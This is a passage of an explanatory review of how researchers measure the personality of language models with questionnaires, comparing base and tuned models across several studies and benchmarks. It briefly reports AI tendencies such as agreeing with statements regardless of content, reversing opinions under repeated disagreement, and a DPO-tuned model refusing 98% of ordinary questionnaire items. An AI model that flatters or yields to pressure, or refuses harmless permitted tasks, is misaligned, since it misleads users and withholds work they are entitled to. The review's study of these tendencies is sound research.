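A language model outputs probabilities for the next piece of text, which researchers turn into a questionnaire answer in one of two ways. They can sample text, drawing words at random according to the probabilities, and look for an answer in the result. Or they can score the options by computing how probable each permitted answer is after the prompt, ignoring everything else the model might have produced.

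Sampling works for chat models but often fails for base models. Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, found that base models tended to continue the questionnaire with more questions, so they studied only chat models. Option scoring always produces an answer, even when the model is far more likely to continue with something else.

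Suppose, with invented numbers, that after a questionnaire item a base model gives "strongly agree" a probability of 3%, the other four options, in order down to "strongly disagree", 1%, 0.5%, 0.3% and 0.2%, and all other text 95%. Taking the most probable option gives a score of 5. Rescaling the five probabilities to add up to 100% and averaging the scores gives 4.26. Sampling text and counting every non-answer as neutral gives about 3.06 on average. For a tuned model that puts nearly all its probability on one option, the three methods give nearly the same score.

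The choice matters as much with real base models. In *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?*, Song, Gupta and colleagues (2023) gave about 1,000 items from the same pool as the MPI to GPT-2, GPT-Neo, GPT-NeoX and OPT models, none of which had post-training. In one version the options had letters, and the researchers counted the most probable letter as the answer. In the other they removed the letters and counted the option whose wording was most probable, adjusting for length. The rest of the prompt could differ too, because they selected the best of 36 templates for each format. GPT-NeoX 20B chose "very accurate" for 98.89% of the items in the first version and "very inaccurate" for 99.80% in the second. Its neuroticism score was 3.60 in the first version and 2.38 in the second, compared with a human mean of 2.80.

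Song and colleagues then left the statement blank. Each model still preferred the option it had mostly chosen for real statements, so the statements had made little difference. To correct for this, the researchers divided each option's probability by its probability in the blank prompt, and the answers became more varied.

After this correction, GPT-NeoX's scores were on average 0.25 points from the human means. Jiang and colleagues had sampled text from the same model and found a gap of 0.51, compared with 0.22 for Alpaca and 0.26 for text-davinci-003. The two studies used different numbers of items, but a change of method may be enough to make a base model look about as human-like as the tuned models that had seemed closer to humans. The corrected scores are still not a sound measure of personality, because they changed with the order of the options. For instance, GPT-Neo's conscientiousness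 score went from 3.14 to 3.60.

### Option order and the letter A

Reversing the order of the options should not change a personality score, and it did not in the studies of people that Gupta and colleagues cite. When Song and colleagues reversed the lettered options without correcting the probabilities, GPT-NeoX's neuroticism score fell from 3.60 to 2.38. All five of its scores in the reversed version exactly match those of a respondent who answers "very inaccurate" to everything. That option was labeled A in the reversed list, as "very accurate" was in the original, so the model had evidently picked A both times.

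A model that gives nearly every item the same answer can still have a human-like standard deviation in its scores. OPT-30B chose "moderately inaccurate" for 93% of the items. That answer scores 2 on a forward-keyed item, where agreement indicates more of the trait, and 4 on a reverse-keyed one. The resulting mix of 2s and 4s has a standard deviation of about 1, which is typical for humans. Jiang and colleagues had used this statistic to judge whether a model was as consistent as a person.

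Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) tested the problem on a larger scale in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. They gave 43 base and tuned models 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The questions cover topics such as sex, health insurance and income rather than personality, but the format is similar. They presented the options in many different orders and measured "A-bias", the difference between how often a model picks the letter A and how often it would if the letters had no influence. Every model had a substantial A-bias, and it was about as strong in tuned models as in base models.

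Averaging over all the orders cancels this bias. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then measured the normalized entropy of the averaged answers, which is 1 when all the options are equally probable and 0 when one option is certain. A yes-no question that 95% of people answer the same way has an entropy of 0.29. In the census data, entropy varies widely between questions. For base models of every size, it was close to 1 on every question, so their averaged answers were close to random guesses.

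Tuned models varied much more from question to question than untuned ones, which suggests that the content of the questions affected their answers. But their answers were not consistently closer to the answers people gave in the census. Tuning clearly reduced the distance only among the largest models, those with over 70 billion parameters. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its answers were still nearer to random guessing than to the census on 19 of the 25 questions.

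Base GPT-3's near-neutral BFI scores, which Li and colleagues averaged over all option orders, may likewise have come largely from guessing.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found that models appeared to best represent the social groups whose answers were most evenly spread. The same was true for two other sets of opinion surveys, with about 1,500 and 2,300 questions. A close match between model and human answers can reflect the human data more than the model, as it can when personality norms are near the midpoint of the scale.

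### Agreeing with opposite statements

A respondent may also be prone to acquiescence, or yes-saying, wherever the option to agree appears in the list. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, use a simple model of it. Leaving out random noise, the answer to an item on a scale from 1 to 5 is

$$x = 3 + k(\theta - 3) + b$$

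where $\theta$ is the respondent's level of the trait, $k$ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one, and $b$ is the bias towards agreeing. The trait pushes answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while the bias pushes them in the same direction. After the scorer reverses the reverse-keyed items, the average score is

$$\theta + b(1 - 2p)$$

where $p$ is the share of reverse-keyed items. Yes-saying has no effect on the score if exactly half the items are reverse-keyed.

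A respondent that is neutral on openness ($\theta = 3$) but always answers one point too high ($b = 1$) gives a 4 to every item. On the BFI's openness scale, where only two of the ten items are reverse-keyed, it scores (8 × 4 + 2 × 2) / 10 = 3.6. A balanced scale would give the correct score of 3.0, and one without reverse-keyed items would give 4.0. The error of 0.6 points is nearly one standard deviation of human scores. If post-training made a model one point more inclined to agree, its openness on the BFI would appear to rise by 0.6 points without any change in the trait.

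Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, measured yes-saying in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B-chat with a 50-item questionnaire that about a million people had answered online. Their "agree bias" is the average score on forward-keyed items minus the average reversed score on reverse-keyed items, which equals $2b$ in the model above. The bias was close to 0 for the average person, 0.6 for GPT-4 and up to 1.5 for the other two models. GPT-4's value was higher than 89% of people's, which is not statistically significant, but the other two were clearly outside the normal human range. A bias of 1.5 means that answers are 0.75 points too high on average, enough to add 0.45 to a BFI openness score.

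The researchers suggest that RLHF could be responsible for the yes-saying, since OpenAI and Meta used it on all three models and human raters may prefer a model that agrees with them. However, they had no base models for comparison. Song and colleagues did test base models. When the answer options had no letters, four of their five main base models chose "very accurate" for every item, wherever that option appeared in the list. Extreme yes-saying can therefore occur without RLHF, although RLHF might still change its strength.

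### Changing the wording of the prompt

Gupta and colleagues gave the 300-item IPIP-NEO to ChatGPT and three sizes of Llama 2 chat, using three prompts from earlier studies. The first puts lettered options after the statement, the second puts numbered options before it, and the third just asks for a number from 1 to 5. For each prompt, they also reversed the options or the direction of the scale. The table shows the average openness score followed by the average neuroticism score.

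| Prompt | ChatGPT | Llama 2 70B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 4.48 / 4.27 | 4.29 / 4.15 | 4.00 / 3.80 | 3.55 / 3.83 |
| Letters, reversed | 4.03 / 4.02 | 4.40 / 4.22 | 3.98 / 4.00 | 3.07 / 2.58 |
| Numbers | 3.32 / 3.20 | 3.11 / 2.95 | 2.11 / 2.47 | 2.85 / 2.80 |
| Numbers, reversed | 3.68 / 3.75 | 3.36 / 3.14 | 3.81 / 3.55 | 2.87 / 3.12 |
| Rating only | 2.57 / 2.52 | 3.90 / 3.95 | 4.43 / 4.64 | 3.07 / 2.43 |
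| Rating only, reversed | 3.60 / 3.55 | 3.37 / 3.32 | 3.07 / 3.15 | 4.31 / 4.55 |

ChatGPT's openness score ranges from 2.57 to 4.48, about three human standard deviations. For each model, the researchers made 30 comparisons between pairs of prompts, six for each trait. The differences were statistically significant in 29 comparisons for ChatGPT, 19 for the 70B version of Llama 2, 26 for the 13B version and 24 for the 7B version. The researchers conclude that self-assessment tests are unreliable for language models.

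But the table probably exaggerates the effect on personality scores. Openness and neuroticism are nearly equal in most cells, although the two traits have little to do with each other. With the reversed letters, Llama 2 13B scores 4.00 on neuroticism with a standard deviation of 0 over 60 items, nearly half of them reverse-keyed. If the researchers had reverse-scored those items, this result would mean that the model agreed with every anxious statement and disagreed with every calm one. Much more likely, the table averages the raw answers, and the model gave the same answer each time.

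If so, the figures mostly measure how much each prompt leads a model to agree. The wording still has an effect, but a uniform shift in agreement largely cancels out on this questionnaire because 40% to 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed. By the formula above, even ChatGPT's shift of 1.91 points would then change a properly scored trait by less than 0.4.

This may help explain a contrary result. *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023) varied how it presented the BFI to four models, including the order of the items, and found that no factor obviously influenced the scores.

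### Missing five-factor structure

Psychologists arrived at the Big Five because people's answers cluster. Someone who agrees with one item about sociability tends to agree with the others, but is not much more or less likely to be tidy. Psychologists use factor analysis to find such clusters in the correlations between items. In human answers to the BFI-2, a 60-item successor to the BFI, each item correlates mainly with the others for its trait, and the correlation is negative when one of the two items is reverse-keyed.

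Sühr and colleagues looked for this structure in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B-chat by telling each model to answer as 100 fictional people, each described in a few short statements such as "I love to hike". Without these personas, the answers varied too little for a factor analysis. None of the models produced the five clusters, and only GPT-4 showed some separation between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items.

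The researchers also measured how well a five-trait model fitted the answers. On their main index, 1 is a perfect fit and psychologists usually want at least 0.95. GPT-4 reached 0.58 at best, GPT-3.5 0.36 and Llama 2 0.32. Human answers to a comparable questionnaire reached only 0.71, so this simple model does not fit people well either. Human answers to the BFI-2 do reach or nearly reach the standard when the model also includes three narrower aspects of each trait and a general tendency to agree with statements. When the researchers tried to fit this fuller model to the language models' answers, the calculation did not converge on a solution.

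Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of how closely a scale's items correlate with each other, did not reveal the problem. It reached 0.94 for Llama 2 and 0.92 for GPT-4, higher than the 0.87 for people. A high alpha is meaningful only if the scale measures one thing, so it cannot by itself show that a model's extraversion score reflects extraversion.

### Stability over time and familiar test items

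A personality trait should also be stable over time. Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2024), in *Personality testing of large language models*, gave seven models the same questionnaires twice, five days apart, and compared the answers item by item. Their main coefficient is 1 if the answers are identical and 0 if they agree no more than by chance. On the five BFI-2 scales, it ranged from 0.53 to 0.97 for Llama 3 but from −0.23 to 0.49 for GPT-4. Llama 3 met the researchers' minimum standard on 17 of all 21 scales, GPT-4o on 16, GPT-3.5 on 14, GPT-4 on 6 and Gemini on 5.

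GPT-4 was less stable than its predecessor, so stability did not simply improve with newer or more capable models. But the study used only two sessions, and its prompts told the models to pretend to be human, so a model could pretend to be a different human each time. The study was also not designed to compare base models with their tuned versions. Stability alone would not show what a score means, because Meyer and colleagues found that yes-saying and its opposite, nay-saying, are also stable within a model.

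Models may also have seen the tests before. The BFI and the IPIP items are freely available, often with their scoring keys, so they probably occur in pretraining text. A model could then give consistent answers because it has learned which items belong together. Meyer and colleagues offer only indirect evidence for this. They found that models' scores depended less on the choice of forward-keyed or reverse-keyed items in personality tests than in risk-taking tests. They suggest that training data may contain more about personality tests, but this is a conjecture, and the two kinds of test differ in other ways.

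A tuned model and its base model share the same pretraining, so familiarity with the items alone would not favour the tuned model. But post-training that teaches a model to answer questions may also help it use what it learned about personality tests in pretraining, which could make its answers more consistent.

### Evidence that large tuned models can pass

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, made the most thorough case that the questionnaires can work. Their preprint now covers 18 models, and a peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They simulated 1,250 respondents per model by combining 50 short self-descriptions, five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the options. Each simulated respondent answered,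 one item at a time, the 300-item IPIP-NEO, the BFI and 11 tests of related characteristics such as aggression and creativity. The researchers scored the answers using the probability the model assigned to each option.

They checked reliability first and then three kinds of validity. Convergent validity means that two questionnaires agree about the same trait. The researchers measured it as the average correlation between IPIP-NEO and BFI scores. Discriminant validity means that this correlation is clearly higher than those between different traits, and they required an average difference of at least 0.40. Criterion validity means that scores correlate with other characteristics as they do in people, for example that agreeable respondents are less aggressive.

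Six of the base models have a tuned version of the same size:

| Model | Same-trait correlation: base | Tuned | Difference from other traits: base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | 0.05 | 0.87 | −0.24 | 0.41 |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.01 | 0.59 | −0.03 | 0.15 |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.01 | 0.82 | −0.05 | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.00 | 0.82 | −0.02 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 | 0.28 | −0.01 | 0.09 |
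| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.40 |

For every base model, a respondent's score on one questionnaire was practically uncorrelated with its score on the other. The tuned versions did far better, especially the larger ones. GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B did best, each with a same-trait correlation of 0.90. Google made Flan-PaLM by instruction-tuning PaLM, so a model can pass these tests without RLHF.

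These results answer several of the objections. Large tuned models do respond to the content of the items, and two differently worded questionnaires give similar scores. Yes-saying can't explain the high reliability either. It raises alpha on a scale with only forward-keyed items, but on a nearly balanced one like the IPIP-NEO, it lowers alpha by making answers to forward- and reverse-keyed items contradict each other. Alpha was in the 0.90s for the tuned version of PaLM 62B but ranged from −0.55 to 0.67 for the base version.

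However, the five traits remain poorly separated. For Llama 2 70B chat, the figures of 0.82 and 0.39 imply an average correlation of about 0.43 between different traits, ignoring sign. For GPT-3.5, the average is 0.56. The Big Five are only weakly correlated in people. The poor separation in the models fits what Sühr and colleagues found with factor analysis.

The tests may also have measured the personalities of the roles the model was given rather than its own. Gupta and colleagues compare the method to asking one person to act out many people and then treating the performances as a population. Consistent performances are evidence that the model can play a role coherently, but not that it has a personality of its own when no role is given.

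The same doubt applies to another of the study's tests. Serapio-García and colleagues had four large tuned models generate social media posts and used software to estimate personality from them. The estimates correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in people. But the prompts for both tasks specified how extraverted or anxious the model should be, so a model that followed the instructions would produce a high correlation. Later studies examined the separate question of whether default self-reports predict behaviour.

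The failure of the base models is the most important result for comparing base and tuned models. If a model's scores on two tests of extraversion are unrelated, it matters little whether their average is close to the human mean. However, both the model and the method contributed to the failure. The prompts were instructions to answer in a way that matched a description, and base models are not trained to follow instructions. A format closer to ordinary text, such as an interview with a described person, might have produced more coherent answers.

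### Tests of current models

Newer models still show some of these faults. In spring 2026, Meyer and colleagues tested 56 tuned models, of which ten were proprietary, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok, and 46 were open, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered the 300-item IPIP-NEO without a persona, and the researchers compared the results with those of 20,993 people.

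Their test uses the raw answers to the two kinds of item. The correlation between the average answers to each kind will be negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait, because those who agree more with the forward-keyed items will agree less with the reverse-keyed ones. It will be positive if they differ mainly in yes-saying. Across the five traits, the correlation was between −0.69 and −0.82 in people and between +0.61 and +0.81 in models. If $\rho$ is this correlation, the share of the differences that comes from yes-saying is $(1+\rho)/2$. That share is 9% to 16% in people and 81% to 90% in models. For neuroticism, it is 9% in people and 84% in models.

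The result held without the five models that gave the same answer to every item, as excluding them changed the correlations only moderately. The researchers also used a larger set of 29 personality and risk-taking measures to compare option probabilities with generated text and to test reversing the order of the options. In every condition, the models' answers looked most consistent on scales with few reverse-keyed items, where bias can be mistaken for a trait.

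Larger open models were only slightly less biased than small ones. The proprietary models did better. Their bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice as large on openness and extraversion.

The 81% to 90% figures describe differences between models, not the accuracy of any one model's score. If every developer trained its models to be equally agreeable, the models would hardly differ in agreeableness, and bias would account for most of the remaining differences even if each score were correct. Similar training is probably not the whole explanation, because the estimated traits clustered near the midpoint of the scale instead of at a shared high or low level.

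The findings are compatible with those of Serapio-García and colleagues, who varied the persona within one model. A large tuned model may play an anxious and a calm character consistently, even if the default answers of two such models differ mainly in how readily they agree with the items. Most comparisons of base and tuned models use default answers, so they need balanced scales and separate results for forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items to show whether a difference lies in the trait rather than in the tendency to agree.

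Meyer and colleagues doubt that post-training causes the bias. If it came from raters preferring agreement, all the tuned models should have leaned towards yes, but some leaned towards no. They could not test this directly because the study included no base models.

Further training can make answers more stable without making them more accurate. In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models, including GPT-3.5, on personal essays by people with known Big Five profiles. They then asked the models to answer the IPIP-NEO questionnaire with each of the 32 possible combinations of high and low traits. Fine-tuning reduced the variance of the answers by roughly 15% to 33%, and the researchers conclude that it makes the questionnaire more reliable. But they calculated the variance across the 32 profiles, which ought to produce different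 answers, so part of the reduction could mean that the models distinguished less between the profiles.

Accuracy did not improve correspondingly. A model choosing high or low at random for each trait would match one profile in 32 on average. The best result in the main comparison was three matches, by Gemma 7B before any training on the essays. Its fine-tuned versions matched one or two. Adding half of the questionnaire's items to the training data made little difference, which is weak evidence that familiarity with a test is not enough to produce the right profile. The paper calls the models "pre-trained" before they were trained on the essays, but they include GPT-3.5, which was already tuned. The paper's results therefore concern the effect of additional training, not the difference between base and chat models.

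## 2024: Which stage of training changes the scores

Some developers of open models release the base version, the chat version and the version between instruction tuning and preference tuning, so researchers can test the effect of each stage separately. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, compared the stages in models built from Llama 2. They used a new test, TRAIT, in which models choose between courses of action instead of rating themselves. Instruction tuning changed the scores a great deal, but the preference tuning that followed, done with DPO, hardly changed them.

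### How TRAIT works

Lee and colleagues began with 71 items from questionnaires for people, 44 from the BFI and 27 from a test of the dark triad. GPT-4 expanded these into 1,600 descriptions that were more specific. One, based on the item about being outgoing and sociable, described a preference for sociable hobbies over solitary ones. For each description, the researchers drew 20 situations at random from ATOMIC10×, a database with 6.45 million entries about everyday events and their likely consequences. GPT-4 picked the five most relevant situations and turned each into a short scenario with a question. It then wrote four answers to each question, two typical of people high on the trait and two typical of people low on it. This produced 8,000 questions, an average of 1,000 for each of the Big Five and the three dark traits.

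In one extraversion question, someone has an invitation to an exclusive show that would be good for networking, but a crucial project is due the next day. Should they go? The four answers are, in shortened form:

- Go, because you will meet new people (high extraversion).
- Go, and make up the work afterwards (high).
- Stay in and finish the project (low).
- Look in for a short time, then return to work (low).

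GPT-4 recommended staying in, which counts towards low extraversion, although a sociable person who takes deadlines seriously could give the same advice. TRAIT records the advice a model gives a user, which may not match the model's self-reported personality. Two graduate students with a background in psychology judged whether the answers to 200 questions were high or low on the trait, and their judgments matched the intended labels 97.5% of the time. So the answers do differ on the trait, but they can also differ in other ways.

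To score a model, the researchers compute the probability it gives each letter from A to D. They do this twice, swapping the positions of the high and low answers, and average each answer's two probabilities. The most probable answer counts as the model's choice, and the trait score is the percentage of questions on which that choice is a high answer. Because of the swap, a model whose choices depended only on the letters would score about 50 on every trait.

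Lee and colleagues compared TRAIT with older tests on eight tuned models. The table gives the percentage of questions the models refused and the percentage on which their answers switched when the researchers changed the prompt, the order of the options or the wording of the question. The yes/no test consists of model-written statements from 2022.

| Test | Refused, free text | Refused, multiple choice | Switched: prompt | Switched: option order | Switched: wording |
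|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFI | 53.9 | 30.8 | 37.2 | 62.0 | 22.9 |
| IPIP-NEO | 49.5 | 28.1 | 44.5 | 62.3 | 24.5 |
| Yes/no test, Big Five | 41.7 | 17.4 | 27.2 | 36.7 | 27.1 |
| TRAIT, Big Five | 3.1 | 0.0 | 31.6 | 33.5 | 24.5 |
| Dark triad questionnaire | 45.7 | 27.7 | 54.7 | 66.5 | 27.3 |
| TRAIT, dark triad | 3.3 | 0.0 | 28.1 | 28.2 | 16.8 |

Models often answered the older items by saying that an AI has no personal preferences, but they almost always gave advice. TRAIT's gain in consistency is smaller. On the Big Five, it is more consistent than the BFI mostly when the answer options are reordered, and on average it is barely more consistent than the yes/no test. Averaging over 1,000 questions evens out random changes in the answers but not systematic ones. For example, GPT-3.5's psychopathy score was 0.4 and 0.2 with two of the prompts and 28.5 with the third.

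### Tuned and base models compared

Lee and colleagues compared the average scores of five tuned models with those of four base models:

| Trait | Tuned models | Base models |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 78.3 | 66.7 |
| Conscientiousness | 91.0 | 81.7 |
| Openness | 56.3 | 67.8 |
| Extraversion | 32.8 | 46.9 |
| Dark triad | 9.3 | 27.0 |

The two groups contain different models of different sizes. The tuned group includes GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a Claude model, but the comparison leaves out their base versions. The base group includes Gemma-2B, with only about two billion parameters. Part of the gap could therefore come from differences in capability. Across a handful of models, agreeableness and conscientiousness correlated at over 0.9 with some standard capability benchmarks.

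The paper's appendix gives scores for base and tuned models from the same families, which allows a fairer comparison. The figures below are averages over three prompts. For Mistral and Gemma, the tuned model comes from a slightly later release than the base model.

| Family | Agreeableness | Extraversion | Openness | Dark triad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.2 → 76.2 | 55.1 → 47.2 | 69.2 → 60.4 | 44.3 → 23.6 |
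| OLMo 7B | 55.7 → 66.7 | 56.1 → 44.5 | 56.7 → 62.1 | 54.8 → 29.0 |
| Gemma 2B | 58.5 → 70.5 | 55.0 → 42.1 | 66.5 → 70.4 | 40.6 → 24.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.5 → 76.6 | 48.4 → 34.6 | 74.9 → 57.7 | 18.4 → 13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 73.8 → 72.4 | 41.3 → 31.7 | 70.6 → 49.3 | 18.0 → 11.7 |

The base versions of Llama 2, OLMo and Gemma score close to 50 on agreeableness and the dark traits, roughly what guessing would produce, and their tuned versions score very differently. The base versions of Llama 3 and Mistral already score much like tuned models on these traits, and their agreeableness is within a few points of their tuned versions'. Some of the apparent personality change in the weaker models may have occurred because tuning taught them to respond to the questions. That can't explain everything, since extraversion fell in all five families.

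Openness fell in three families and rose in two. On ordinary questionnaires, Han and colleagues found that it tends to rise with post-training.

### From Llama 2 to Tülu 2

For the staged comparison, Lee and colleagues used Tülu 2, a predecessor of the Tülu 3 recipe. Its developers trained Llama2-7B on Tulu2Mix, a collection of instructions with answers, to make Tulu2-7B-SFT. They then applied DPO with a preference dataset called UltraFeedback to make Tulu2-7B-DPO. These are the average scores over three prompts:

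| Trait | Llama2-7B | Tulu2-7B-SFT | Tulu2-7B-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 53.2 | 76.0 | 75.4 |
| Conscientiousness | 75.6 | 85.8 | 85.9 |
| Extraversion | 55.1 | 35.3 | 35.0 |
| Neuroticism | 33.9 | 20.2 | 22.0 |
| Openness | 69.2 | 63.2 | 61.9 |
| Psychopathy | 48.1 | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| Machiavellianism | 42.7 | 14.9 | 13.7 |
| Narcissism | 42.1 | 9.8 | 8.6 |

The paper reports that agreeableness rose by 22.9 points with instruction tuning and by 0.6 with DPO. Those figures match the scores for one of the three prompts. Averaged over all three, agreeableness rose by 22.8 points with instruction tuning and fell by 0.6 with DPO, so the direction of the DPO effect depends on the prompt. The choice of prompt often mattered more than DPO. For example, the psychopathy score of Tulu2-7B-SFT ranged from 4.1 to 27.2 across prompts.

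TRAIT has no human scores, because Lee and colleagues gave the test only to models. The results show which way training moves the answers, but not whether it brings them closer to people's. For example, agreeableness rose from 53.2 to 76.0 with instruction tuning. The tuned model would be more human-like than the base model only if people averaged above 64.6, the midpoint between those scores.

### What the training data contained

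To explain why the two stages differed, Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on TRAIT's questions and answers. It labels a text with the most relevant of the eight traits and a high or low level of that trait. On items from the IPIP-NEO-120, it got the trait right 65% of the time and the level right 94% of the time.

The researchers ran the classifier on the training data and calculated each trait's balance, which is the share of examples showing a high level of the trait minus the share showing a low level. For the preference data, they subtracted the balance of the rejected answers from that of the preferred ones, because DPO trains the model on the contrast between the two.

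In Tulu2Mix, the sign of the balance matched the direction of the score change for every trait except narcissism. The balance was +0.80 for agreeableness, which rose, and −1.56 for extraversion, which fell. In UltraFeedback, every trait's balance was within 0.005 of zero. By the classifier's measure, the preferred answers were about as agreeable, anxious or outgoing as the rejected ones, so they gave DPO almost no signal about these traits.

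This explanation is plausible but loosely supported, because the size of an imbalance is a poor guide to the size of the effect. Openness had by far the largest imbalance in Tulu2Mix (−31.07) but fell by only 8.2 points on the prompt the paper used, while psychopathy had an imbalance of −0.26 and fell by 49.8 points. The researchers found a correlation of 0.79 between balance and score change when they averaged over several models, but they left out openness as an outlier. Including it lowers the correlation to about 0.19.

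A stronger test is to retrain on different data. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did this in *Value Drifts* for stances on contested topics such as immigration and abortion, though not for personality. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models on different instruction datasets and had GPT-4o classify the models' answers to 550 questions as supportive, neutral or opposed. On immigration, a small Llama 3 model's probability of a neutral answer rose by 0.38 after training on WildChat, a set of real conversations with GPT-3.5. When the same base model was trained on Alpaca's data instead, its probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. These shifts matched the datasets, since 72.3% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

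Bhatia and colleagues then applied three preference-tuning methods, including PPO and DPO. They describe the further changes from training on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences, as minimal, although one method raised support on climate change by 0.27. They suspected that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets differed mostly in style, so they generated new pairs in which the two answers took opposite sides. When the supportive answers were marked as preferred, DPO raised the Llama model's support on immigration by 0.53, but PPO, the algorithm in the original RLHF recipe, left that support unchanged. PPO penalizes drift from the instruction-tuned model, which kept the stances from changing, and a weaker penalty allowed larger shifts.

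If personality scores behave like stances, the effect of preference tuning depends on the algorithm, the strength of the penalty and the contrast in the data. The Tülu 2 comparison tested only one combination of the three, and its data had little contrast in personality.

### Why one DPO run cannot rule out an effect of RLHF

The DPO stage in the Tülu 2 comparison used AI preferences from UltraFeedback instead of human feedback. Human raters might reward warmth or confidence differently. DPO also trains on a fixed set of answers, whereas RLHF in the strict sense scores new answers that the model produces during training.

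Lee and colleagues' appendix contains a possible counterexample. It includes an instruction-tuned Mistral model and Zephyr-7B, a DPO model from the same project. Zephyr scores higher on neuroticism (40.0 against 23.1), and does so with all three prompts. It scores lower on agreeableness (67.2 against 73.7). Lee and colleagues do not state that Zephyr was trained from this Mistral model, so the differences may not be due to DPO alone. But both are much larger than any change at the DPO stage in the Tülu 2 comparison.

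DPO also seems to have made the model refuse more self-report questions, a problem TRAIT was designed to avoid. Averaged over three prompts, Tulu2-7B-SFT refused 55% of the BFI's items and Tulu2-7B-DPO refused 98%, even though the model's personality, judged by its advice, had barely changed.

If a model picks up RLHF habits by training on another chatbot's answers during instruction tuning, a comparison of training stages would attribute those habits to instruction tuning. Bhatia and colleagues think their WildChat models became neutral because the example answers came from GPT-3.5, which tends to respond neutrally.

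### Later tests on open checkpoints

Developers of the OLMo and Tülu models now release checkpoints from several stages of post-training. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026) included 23 intermediate checkpoints in a study of 206 open models. Eight were saved after instruction tuning, seven after DPO and eight after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

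The researchers built their questionnaire's two 24-item scales from patterns in models' own answers to psychological tests. One scale covers warmth, absorption and a sense of meaning. The other covers distress, loss of control, personal flaws and ambitions that break social norms. Neither measures the Big Five, though the second overlaps with neuroticism and the dark traits. In the OLMo sequences, the large changes on the second scale came with instruction tuning, and later stages refined them without reversing them.

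That agrees with the Tülu 2 result, but the change from base model to instruction tuning may be exaggerated because the base models were tested differently. In a pilot test, a base model gave usable answers only about 5% of the time in a chat format. The researchers therefore gave base models a plain prompt and allowed them to output only valid numbers, while nearly all the tuned models answered freely, mostly in their usual chat format. This difference matters much less for comparisons between the later stages.

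DPO had a larger effect in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026), which examined how the effects of assigned personas change during training. In OLMo 3, the total change relative to the previous stage was 0.868 for DPO and 0.892 for instruction tuning. DPO made the persona effects 1.8 times as strong, and most of the change was a uniform strengthening of the existing pattern. Preference tuning might therefore affect how strongly a model plays an assigned character even when its default scores stay about the same.

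### A behavioural test of one Llama 3.1 pair

In *MTI*, Jeong (2026) looked for effects of post-training on what the author calls temperament, measured through behaviour instead of answers about personality. The study covers ten small models, including the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. All four scores run from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | What the score reflects | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
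| Reactivity | How much answers vary when only the phrasing or setting changes | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Compliance | How often the model reverses its opinion under repeated disagreement | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Sociality | How much an emotional context adds words of concern or support | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Resilience | How well quality holds up under overload, contradictions and false premises | 0.54 | 0.95 |

Jeong attributes the changes to RLHF and suggests that sociality may be fixed during pretraining, but stresses that this is only a hypothesis because it rests on a single pair of models. Comparing the two models also cannot isolate the effect of RLHF, because they differ by all the stages of Meta's post-training.

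The scores may also misrepresent the base model, which needed a different prompt format. Scripts counted keywords and applied fixed rules, and no human rater checked the results. A base model that rambles without taking a position has no opinion to reverse, so a compliance score of 0.00 does not necessarily mean that it kept to a position. Resilience is the quality of answers under stress divided by their quality without it, so consistently poor answers can score well. The base model got a perfect 1.00 for resisting false premises, slightly above the tuned model's 0.97. Jeong attributes this to the base model's lack of the cooperative disposition needed to engage with the premises at all.

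## 2025: Matched pairs of base and tuned models

The comparison of training stages in Llama 2 covered a single model. Han and colleagues compared six base models with their tuned versions and tested whether the tuned models' self-reports predicted their behaviour in other tasks. The tuned models gave steadier and more coherent self-reports, but these predicted their behaviour poorly.

### Six pairs and 27 runs

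The six models were Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B. Each tuned model started from the base model it is compared with, so, unlike in the GPT-3 studies, size and pretraining text cannot explain the differences between the two.

Each model answered the BFI and the Self-Regulation Questionnaire, which asks about self-control and the pursuit of goals. The researchers used three system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation): an empty one, "You are a helpful assistant" and "Respond to instructions". With three temperatures and three repetitions, this gave 27 answers to every item.

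The base and tuned models got slightly different prompts. The prompt for base models ended with "My rating is" so that a number would be a natural continuation. Earlier tests had shown that such details can change a base model's scores, so the match within each pair is close but not perfect.

### More open and agreeable, less neurotic

To compare the two groups, Han and colleagues used a logistic regression that works backwards, from the scores to the kind of model. It takes the six scores from a run and estimates the probability $p$ that a tuned model produced them:

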